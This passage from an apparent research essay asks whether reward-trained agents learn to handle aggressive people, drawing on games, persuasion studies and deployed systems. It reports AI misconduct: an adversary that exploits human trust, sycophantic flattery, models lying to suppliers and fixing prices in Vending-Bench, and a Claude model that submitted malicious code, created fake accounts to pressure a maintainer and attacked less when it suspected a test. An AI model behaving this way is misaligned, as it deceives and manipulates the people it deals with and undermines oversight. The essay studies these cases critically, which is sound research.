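The third task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a person receives 20 units and hands over an amount *x*, which the researchers triple. The adversary then returns an amount *y*. The payoffs for the round are

person: 20 − *x* + *y*

adversary: 3*x* − *y*

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on the same model of human behaviour, built from data on 232 people. One was rewarded for its own earnings. In tests with 209 people, it repaid generously at first, so that people handed over more, then cut its repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

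The other adversary was rewarded more for a smaller gap between the two players' total earnings. With 155 people, it left a significantly smaller gap than random repayment did. The payoffs in a round are equal when *y* = 2*x* − 10. For example, if the person invests 10 and gets 10 back, both players end the round with 20. If the person invests less than 5, the adversary ends up behind even if it returns nothing. So this adversary also had a reason to encourage larger investments, and it made high repayments in the early rounds, as the first one did.

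The agent thus learned to win trust as a by-product of pursuing either of two quite different goals, as Silver and colleagues would predict, and its reward determined whether it then abused that trust. Even the fairer reward captured only part of what people want from a partner, because it is the same whether both players earn 15 or 30 in a round.

The game also shows how a reward maximiser can handle people it has given good reason to be angry. People can retaliate by investing less if the adversary cheats them in round six, but not if it cheats them in round ten, the last round. The adversary that maximised its earnings had no reason to soothe anyone after that. Dezfouli and colleagues did not measure how people felt about their treatment.

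Later work studies how to detect this kind of steering and whether it also occurs in conversation. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, replaces the opaque model of human choice with a network of only four hidden units that researchers can inspect, and proposes a way to audit systems for covert manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI adviser. They moved towards harmful options significantly more often when the adviser was covertly manipulative than when it was neutral.

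### Agents that expect copies of themselves

When an agent and a person share a goal, the person's mistakes lower the agent's reward too. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the human's most damaging move and expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects the human to help it reach a reward of 8, but gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

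Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents cooperate better with people after training with an imitation of them. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill a pot with onions, wait for the soup and serve it. Both cooks receive the same reward for each soup. Some agents had trained by self-play and others in a population of agents that learned together. A third kind had trained with a network that imitated people, which the researchers built from a small set of recorded games. Each of 60 participants played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents that had trained with the imitation of people earned significantly more overall. They did better than both other kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the two in the rest.

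The other agents often failed because they acted as if their partners would behave like them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved as if both cooks would go round in the same direction. When a person came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave way. It did this because its partner had never been in the way during training. The agent had not learned to intimidate anyone, although its behaviour looked like bullying. People also adapted to the agents' habits, which probably made the agents look more capable than they were.

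### Learning from bad cooks

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cooperate with people without any imitation of human play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each, from the beginning, middle and end of its training. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96 versions. In a study with 114 people, teams that included this agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the other agents tested, including one that had trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner.

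Training with incompetent partners was essential. Some agents trained with both early and fully trained versions of their partners, and others only with fully trained ones. When paired with an untrained partner, the first group delivered 8.6 soups per game together with that partner, and the second group 1.0. With a network that imitated people, the figures were 10.6 and 4.7. This is some of the best evidence that an agent can learn from reward to deal with human error without a description of it, although the designers still had to choose a suitable set of partners.

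Unlike half-trained agents, people also have tastes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and insists on making tomato soup, although onion soup would serve the same purpose in fewer moves. Judged by the game's reward, this person is irrational. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method, with partners who all made onion soup, spoiled the person's tomato soup. More training with unskilled partners who made onion soup would not have prepared the agent for this preference.

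*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like at the next step, which is hard without anticipating the partner. It learned to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was competent, because it could rely on the partner to add another. With a poor partner, it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

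Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of agent with 73 people in two kitchens. Their agent scored highest, even though it had never seen either kitchen and most of the other agents had trained in them. People also rated it less frustrating than the others and less likely to get in their way.

Those ratings are relevant to the example of the angry aggressor because the agent was rewarded only for soup, and people's feelings improved as a by-product. However, the agent was compared with clumsier agents, and annoying people less than they did doesn't show that it could calm someone who was already annoyed.

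*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, in which a language model writes a policy as a computer program, tests it with a copy of itself and revises it. The table gives average scores in one kitchen of a harder version of Overcooked. The unfamiliar partners came from separate runs of the same method.

| Method | With a copy of itself | With an unfamiliar partner |
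|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by self-play | 195 | 40 |
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 213 | 211 |

Both methods relied on results from self-play, but the language model could also use its general knowledge and had instructions to prepare for unfamiliar partners. Its success is therefore stronger evidence about the model's prior knowledge than about reward. Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with live participants. For the card game Hanabi, they used bots, some trained on records of human games.

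### Diplomacy

In Overcooked the players share a goal, whereas in the board game Diplomacy they switch between being allies and enemies. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players give their orders at the same time and may use their units to support each other's moves. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from the orders.

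Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without any human data. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, six copies of DORA easily beat a single agent that had learned from human games, but a single DORA did poorly against six such agents.

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the full game probably has several equilibria and that self-play had led DORA to one that people do not use. This supports Silver and colleagues' doubts about equilibrium as a standard of social intelligence. But it also shows that an agent can maximise reward very well among its own copies and still play poorly among others.

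In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the same group reports that it is not enough to start self-play from an imitation of people, because the agents drift away from human habits as they train. The researchers therefore gave their next agent, Diplodocus, a penalty for departing from human play. For a policy π, it maximises

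*u*(π) − *c* · *D*(π, τ)

where *u*(π) is the expected reward, τ is a policy that imitates people, *D* measures how far π departs from τ, and *c* sets the size of the penalty. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy chooses each action *a* with a probability proportional to

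τ(*a*) · exp(*u*(*a*)/*c*)

Suppose people in some position support their neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and that attacking is worth 1 more than supporting. With *c* = 10, the agent attacks 11% of the time, close to the human rate. With *c* = 1 it attacks 23% of the time, and with *c* = 0.1 it almost always attacks. If τ made every action equally likely, the formula would be the quantal response model with a precision of 1/*c*. Basing τ on human records instead lets the model include habits that payoffs do not explain.

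Diplodocus models its co-players as having a range of values of *c*, while it plays with a low value itself. It therefore predicts human-like play from others but pursues reward more single-mindedly than they do. Two versions of it played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one bot and six humans, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

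Later in 2022, Meta announced Cicero, which could also negotiate in ordinary English. It planned its moves with a method similar to Diplodocus's and wrote its messages with a language model that learned from conversations in human games. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Cicero decided what to do partly through reinforcement learning, but it learned how to talk to people by imitating them.

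These results don't refute "Reward is enough", because DORA trained only with copies of itself. But they do show that an agent's success with people depends heavily on what designers substitute for people in training. A pool of good and bad cooks was enough in a small kitchen, but the successful Diplomacy agents needed records of how people play, and self-play would be unlikely to lead an agent to invent English.

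### Arguing with people

Cicero used conversation to play a game. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion outside a game, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's views, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

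| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

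Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did. An agent rewarded for changing people's minds would therefore have little reason to check its facts.

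The study provides little evidence of how much this skill comes from reward. The AI systems were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers told them to use a strategy taken from earlier research. Companies train such models partly by reward and partly on human writing, and the experiments do not separate their effects. The researchers did not use participants' donations or changes of opinion as a reward for further training.

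It is also doubtful that presenting many facts would work on someone in a rage. Zhu and colleagues found that long, polite replies often failed with simulated users who were pressuring the agent. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants disagreed with a policy but were not in conflict with the persuader.

### Helping people who disagree

Some trials have used AI to make real disagreements less hostile. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control and had them chat online. In some pairs, a language model suggested how one person could rephrase messages before sending them, to help the other feel understood. The suggestions improved the tone and reported quality of the conversations without changing people's views on policy. The designers chose the conversational techniques in advance, so the model did not learn them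 through reward maximisation.

Tessler and colleagues (2024) came closer to training by reward in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their system read the opinions of a small group and drafted statements that the members might all accept. A second model predicted how each member would rate the drafts, and the system used these predictions to choose one. Participants preferred the chosen statements to those written by human mediators, and their views tended to converge. Choosing drafts by predicted ratings is a form of judge reward that directly favours agreement.

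In both trials, the AI was a third party to a disagreement between people. An agent facing an aggressor has a harder task, because it is the target of the anger and anything it says may look self-serving. Both trials also concerned political differences, which people can discuss without being furious.

### Anger with real stakes

In experiments with volunteers, researchers can assign people at random to different agents, so they can be fairly sure that the agent caused any difference in behaviour. Volunteers also make real mistakes, whereas a simulated user makes only the mistakes that its model contains.

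But the participants in these studies had little to be angry about. In the trust game, each unit was worth one cent. Someone who handed over nothing would have earned $2.00 over the ten rounds, plus a fixed 40 cents. People could close the browser if the agent annoyed them. A tenant facing eviction or a patient whose insurer has refused treatment cannot leave the dispute so easily, and may be willing to lose a lot to hurt the other side.

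High stakes may not always make the agent's task harder, since someone with a lot to lose also has more reason to accept a reasonable settlement. But experiments played for pennies cannot establish which effect is stronger, or for whom.

The samples are also too small to reveal rare disasters. If one angry person in 500 responded to a certain kind of apology with violence, a study of 73 angry people would have only about a 14% chance of including one such case. The real studies are even less informative, because the people most likely to lash out may never sign up. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not choose to have such conversations may respond differently.

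Most of the studies also end when the session does, whereas an aggressor can come back. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. Calm may fade at a different rate from a change of opinion, but a measurement taken five minutes after an apology would not show whether the calm lasts.

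Researchers cannot ethically make volunteers furious enough to become dangerous. They could instead recruit people who are already in a dispute, such as customers with an unresolved complaint, and randomly assign them to an AI or a human negotiator. Anger ratings taken right after the conversation would matter less than whether the two sides settled, how much the settlement cost, and whether the customer returned with the same complaint months later.

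## What deployed systems have done

People who use deployed systems often have more at stake than volunteers in experiments, but it is harder to tell why an agent treated them as it did. An agent's behaviour may come from reward in training, from a goal that its operator wrote into the prompt, or from imitation of human text. Companies rarely disclose enough about training to separate these causes, and few use a comparison group. Most known cases became public because something went wrong or because a company wanted to show a success, so they are not a random sample.

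### Rewarding users' approval

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

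OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

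A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives 0.6 to a frank reply and 0.4 to a flattering one, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the frank reply earns more by

0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.3*w* = 0.2 − 0.5*w*

The flattering reply therefore wins once *w* is above 0.4, although the main signal still prefers the frank one.

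This OpenAI update is the clearest deployed case of a model being rewarded for pleasing people, because OpenAI itself identified the reward signal and said which way it pushed the model. The size of the signal's contribution is uncertain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

The behaviour also shows that pleasing an angry person can make them angrier. If a user is furious with the chatbot, giving way may both please and calm them. But a user who is furious with a colleague may prefer a reply that agrees the colleague is impossible to one that suggests talking to them. If so, rewarding the model for approval teaches it to encourage the quarrel.

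OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The user trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval was a poor target.

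OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Like a higher discount factor, this gives later consequences more weight. Williams and colleagues had already seen models learn to manipulate simulated users for good ratings, so the risk was known before the release.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that it had scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On prompts written to elicit sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. The designers had already identified and measured the fault, so the improvement is not evidence that a general reward corrects such faults on its own.

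*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how sycophantic AI affects real conflicts. It found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a sycophantic model made people more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better, so training on such ratings would favour them.

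### Negotiating with hotels

Fliggy, a travel platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a language model to call hotels and ask them to lower their room prices. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained it with a method called Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), which combines three rewards. The main one, *R*, comes from a model of which replies people prefer, trained on pairs of better and worse replies. A judge model then deducts points for breaking a written rubric, and simple programmed rules check matters such as format and forbidden terms. If *E* is the total from the judge and the rules, limited to between −100 and 100, the agent receives

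*R* × (1 + *E*/100) when *R* is positive

*R* × (1 − *E*/100) when *R* is negative

Under the rubric, the agent should soothe the hotel's representative if they are agitated, and it loses 5 points if it ignores the emotion and keeps pressing for a lower price. If the representative is calm, the agent loses 5 points for not pressing. It loses 30 points if it wrongly assumes that the hotel has agreed. With a main reward of 0.6, a 5-point penalty lowers the total to 0.57, and a 30-point penalty lowers it to 0.42.

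The agent therefore soothes because its designers asked it to, not as a by-product of pursuing lower prices. They also instructed it to show empathy, and the training examples rank replies that acknowledge the hotel's concerns above blunt repetitions of the price. When Zeng and colleagues saw a new kind of failure, they could edit the rubric or add a rule and continue training. This is convenient for a business, but it means that people kept supplying social knowledge after the system was in use.

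Three human experts rated 30 real conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. REPO averaged 4.63, compared with 3.43 for the original model and 4.30 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The experts also examined 45 conversations chosen because an earlier model had made mistakes in them. REPO fixed 93% of these, the same share as two simpler methods that learned directly from examples. But REPO fixed 76% without any remaining problem, and no other method did so for more than 44%.

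Zeng and colleagues then tested the system in 9,653 real conversations.

| | Older system | REPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel responded after the agent's first message | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| Price requests that ended in agreement | 19.3% | 25.3% |

The success rate was comparable to that of human staff. This is rare evidence from real customers with a comparison group, but the older system recognised the other person's intent rather than being a language model trained in another way, so the test cannot separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of using a newer kind of system. It also did not measure whether agitated hoteliers became calmer or whether hotels later regretted the lower prices.

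In one reply that Zeng and colleagues present as better than the human-written answer, the agent tells a hotel that several nearby competitors have already cut their prices. The agent's instructions forbid it to make things up and state that it knows only the target price and the current price. The claim may have been true, but the agent had no evident way to check it. Hua and colleagues' trained buyer also learned to cite market prices that it did not know.

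### A real shop that gave way

Zeng and colleagues had to train their model out of an assistant's habits, such as apologising too much and offering help outside its job. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows the harm such habits can do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, made it the owner of a vending machine and gave it the task of generating profits. The profit goal was in the prompt, and neither company trained the model to be a shopkeeper.

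Anthropic reports that staff talked the agent, nicknamed Claudius, into issuing many discount codes, and that it gave away items from crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added a second agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared an underlying model and many blind spots. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request helped more than the chief executive did.

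Claudius remained easy to deceive. One employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that another employee had won the job. It also tried to deter theft in ways that would not have worked. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, it proposed messaging the unknown thieves to demand payment, then tried to hire the person who had reported them as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

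Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested the system in their newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. The reporters and many of Anthropic's staff were trying to break the system, so these customers were more adversarial than a normal shop's. But they were enjoying themselves, and none was in a rage.

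Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, rewarding helpfulness led the agent to appease people when its job was to run a business. But the company did not compare Claudius with a similar model that lacked this training. It suggests reinforcement learning that rewards sound business decisions only as a possible future remedy.

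One episode looks more like imitation of human text. Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. No reward or instruction appears to have favoured this behaviour, though Anthropic does not know what triggered it.

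### Simulated shops that deceived

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulates the same kind of business. Each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can, and Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranks models by their final bank balance. Some of the simulated suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a variant called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. The bank balance is a score and a goal in the prompt, but it is not a training reward because the models do not update their policies from it.

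In these simulations, recent models have mostly stood firm or deceived others. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the latest results. The table shows each model's average final balance when it ran a business alone, and describes its conduct in both versions of the test.

| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
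| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

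Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol undercut two rival models, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, after they agreed to a minimum price it had proposed. All three bought drinks at $1.50, and the agreed minimum was $2.15. GPT-5.6 Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. If customers had split evenly at $2.15, each model would have made about 22 cents in profit per customer, averaged over all customers. If they all went to the cheapest seller, GPT-5.6 Sol would make 64 cents per customer until the others responded.

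TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games.

Project Vend and Vending-Bench both told Claude models to make money, but the earlier models gave in to real customers, while the later ones refused refunds to simulated customers. A profit goal in the prompt does not determine how an agent treats people, and Glukhov made a similar objection about reward. The models, customers and set-ups all differed, so the comparison cannot show which of these changed the behaviour.

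Deception was also not necessary for high earnings, since GPT-6 Astra did not lie and earned the most. Honesty and profit may still conflict somewhat within a given company's models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and showed none of their other deceptive behaviour, but performed worse.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes such misconduct to training environments that reward it, and suggests that the models then rationalise it. This guess is plausible, because training that rewards completed tasks could favour deception. But Andon Labs did not train these models and cannot compare versions with and without the suspected rewards. Lying about a rival's offer is also a common bargaining tactic, so a model told to make money could have learned it from human text.

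Newer models have had less chance to misbehave towards real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial in which Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon $1,000 for each business they started. The rules required easy refunds and forbade contacting strangers to sell to them. All 15 businesses lost money, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists only 12 sales between them. So few sales provide almost no evidence about how the agents would treat an angry customer.

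### Fake accounts as social pressure

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project while pursuing its task. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

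The institute also replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear when a model does not suspect a test.

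Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The test ran with internet access on and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks off, so its conditions differed from ordinary use.

The agent was the aggressor, and the maintainer was not hostile. Several user accounts can make one agent's request look like the view of many people, so the tactic depends on how people respond to one another. This partly fits Silver and colleagues' argument, because the social pressure served another goal, but someone else had set that goal in the task. Neither report shows that reward in training caused the behaviour, and the model could have learned the tactic from descriptions of similar campaigns by people.

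### Designed responses to hostile users

Companies can specify how an agent responds to hostility rather than leave it to what the agent learns. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its chat application when a user is persistently abusive or keeps asking for harmful content. Claude is supposed to do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructed it not to end a conversation if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

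Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly as a precaution, in case its models have welfare that matters. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it could. This tendency may therefore have come from training, but people decided to give the model that option and set the conditions for using it.

Ending a conversation is a form of avoidance. It stops the abuse in that exchange without requiring the agent to understand why the user is angry, but the user can start a new conversation. An agent trained only on users' ratings would be unlikely to learn this response, because users probably wouldn't give a thumbs-up to an agent that had just cut them off. Avoidance is also less useful when the agent has a job to finish. If Fliggy's negotiator hangs up on a furious hotelier, for example, it doesn't get the lower price.

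## Evidence from animals and people

Silver and colleagues meant their hypothesis to cover natural intelligence too, so how animals and people handle aggressors also counts as evidence. An animal or person may learn from reward how to deal with an aggressor, inherit the ability, or acquire it from companions and teachers. The behaviour can look the same in all three cases, so the most useful studies distinguish between them.

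### Restraint without learning

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to fights between animals. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, recalls that this was unexpected at first, since the theory was developed to analyse human conflicts. The best-known model from this work is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals of the same species compete for a prize. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while a Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks.

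Suppose that winning the prize adds 2 offspring and an injury takes away 6. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or get hurt, so each averages (2 − 6)/2 = −2. Two Doves average 1 each. The table shows the average change in offspring for the animal on the left.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

If a share *p* of the population plays Hawk, the averages are

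Hawk: −2*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 4*p*

Dove: 1 − *p*

These are equal when *p* is 1/3. When Hawks are rarer than that, they leave more offspring than Doves and spread, and when they are more common, they leave fewer. As long as an injury lowers an animal's payoff by more than the prize raises it, the equilibrium share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives an example with the same prize and a loss of 10 from an injury, where Hawks make up 20%.

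The animals in this model don't learn. They inherit their way of fighting, and restraint persists because animals that fight too recklessly leave fewer offspring. But animals that learned from their own wins and injuries could also end up playing Hawk a third of the time, so we can't tell by counting fights in the wild whether restraint comes from selection or from learning.

A Dove deals with an aggressor by giving in. In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price instead favoured deterrence by a "retaliator", an animal that holds back at first but escalates if its opponent does. In a population of retaliators, everyone averages 1, and a lone Hawk gets −2 from every contest. But Doves do just as well as retaliators while there are no Hawks, so their numbers can drift upwards. With these payoffs, Hawks can invade once Doves make up more than three quarters of the population.

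Animals can also settle a contest by convention. If the owner of a territory always fights for it and a latecomer always retreats, nobody gets hurt. Each animal gets an average payoff of 1 if it is the owner half the time, while a Hawk that ignored the convention would average 0.

### Making peace after a fight

Many social animals have signals that can stop an attack, such as crouching or flattening the ears. Biologists call these appeasement displays, although the animal may concede the fight and give up nothing else.

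Some animals also make peace after a fight. De Waal and van Roosmalen (1979), in *Reconciliation and consolation among chimpanzees*, recorded how a large colony at Arnhem Zoo behaved after fights. Former opponents often came into friendly contact soon afterwards. They preferred contact with each other over contact with other chimpanzees, and behaved in special ways when they met. De Waal (2004), in *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, mentions a kiss and an embrace at such reunions, and says researchers have since documented reunions in many other animals, including hyenas and dolphins.

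Reconciling can be risky, because the victim may have to approach an animal that has just attacked it. *Vocalizations during post-conflict affiliations from victims toward aggressors* reviews evidence that the way animals reconcile varies with this risk and with their relationship. Stump-tailed macaques groom or sit with former opponents who are kin or friends, but use sexual gestures, such as mounting, with other opponents. Male hamadryas baboons who are not friends often smack their lips from a distance.

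The same paper describes the usual explanation, that animals reconcile when they benefit from keeping a relationship stable. This explanation fits reward maximisation well but does not hold everywhere. Cordoni and Norscia (2014), in *Peace-Making in Marsupials*, studied red-necked wallabies at a Berlin zoo and found that friends and relatives were no more likely to reconcile than others. The wallabies reconciled after about 27% of conflicts, after allowing for contacts that would have happened anyway. Reconciliation was associated with fewer further attacks on the victim and less anxious scratching by both animals.

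Attacks became less likely after the wallabies reconciled, which is evidence that reconciliation pacifies aggressors. But the wallabies reconciled after mild conflicts and not after intense ones. Calmer aggressors may also have been more willing to reconcile, which would make reconciliation look more effective than it was.

### Young monkeys with peaceful companions

*Modification of reconciliation behavior through social experience* (De Waal and Johanowicz, 1993) reports an experiment that helps separate learning from inheritance. Rhesus macaques rarely reconcile, while stump-tailed macaques often do. The researchers housed young monkeys of both species together for five months, then observed the rhesus monkeys with only their own species. A comparison group of rhesus monkeys, matched for age and sex, went through the same procedure without the stump-tails.

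The experimental monkeys tripled the share of their fights that they reconciled. The change was gradual and lasted after the stump-tails had gone, so the rhesus monkeys were not merely responding to friendlier partners. Inheritance does not fix how often a rhesus monkey makes peace, even if it explains why the two species normally differ.

The experiment does not show how the monkeys learned. A rhesus monkey may have learned from reward, finding that friendly approaches brought grooming instead of a bite. It may also have copied the stump-tails, or become less tense in a group where, as de Waal reports, physical aggression was rare.

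Upbringing seems to matter in apes too. In *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, victims of aggression who had grown up with their mothers were more likely to reconcile than orphans. But orphans have lost both a teacher and a source of security, so it is unclear from this comparison whether they reconcile less because they lack a skill or because they are more afraid.

### A baboon troop that stayed peaceful

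A troop of olive baboons in Kenya let researchers look for the rewards behind a peaceful culture. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes how the troop's more aggressive males began competing with a neighbouring troop for food at a tourist lodge's rubbish pit. Between 1983 and 1986, tuberculosis from infected meat killed all the males who did this, 46% of the troop's adult males, and the less aggressive ones survived.

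Male baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence, and by 1993 newcomers had replaced all the surviving males. The troop was still unusually peaceful. Its males fought about as often as males elsewhere, but they attacked females less, and high-ranking males harassed the lowest-ranking ones less. Low-ranking males did not have the raised stress hormones found in the troop's low-ranking males before the outbreak.

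Sapolsky and Share tested whether the residents had trained the newcomers by rewarding gentleness or punishing aggression. They compared five males who joined this troop with 12 who joined more typical ones, and checked whether each kind of response became more or less common in the 20 minutes after a newcomer had been friendly or aggressive. They found no sign that females rewarded friendliness or became less friendly after aggression, or that resident males punished aggression. The females groomed newcomers sooner and sat near them more often than females in the typical troops did, regardless of how the newcomers behaved.

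The researchers conclude that newcomers probably either copied the residents or became less aggressive because the females treated them well. They also checked whether the troop was peaceful only because it had two females for every male, but five other troops with at least that many looked more like ordinary troops.

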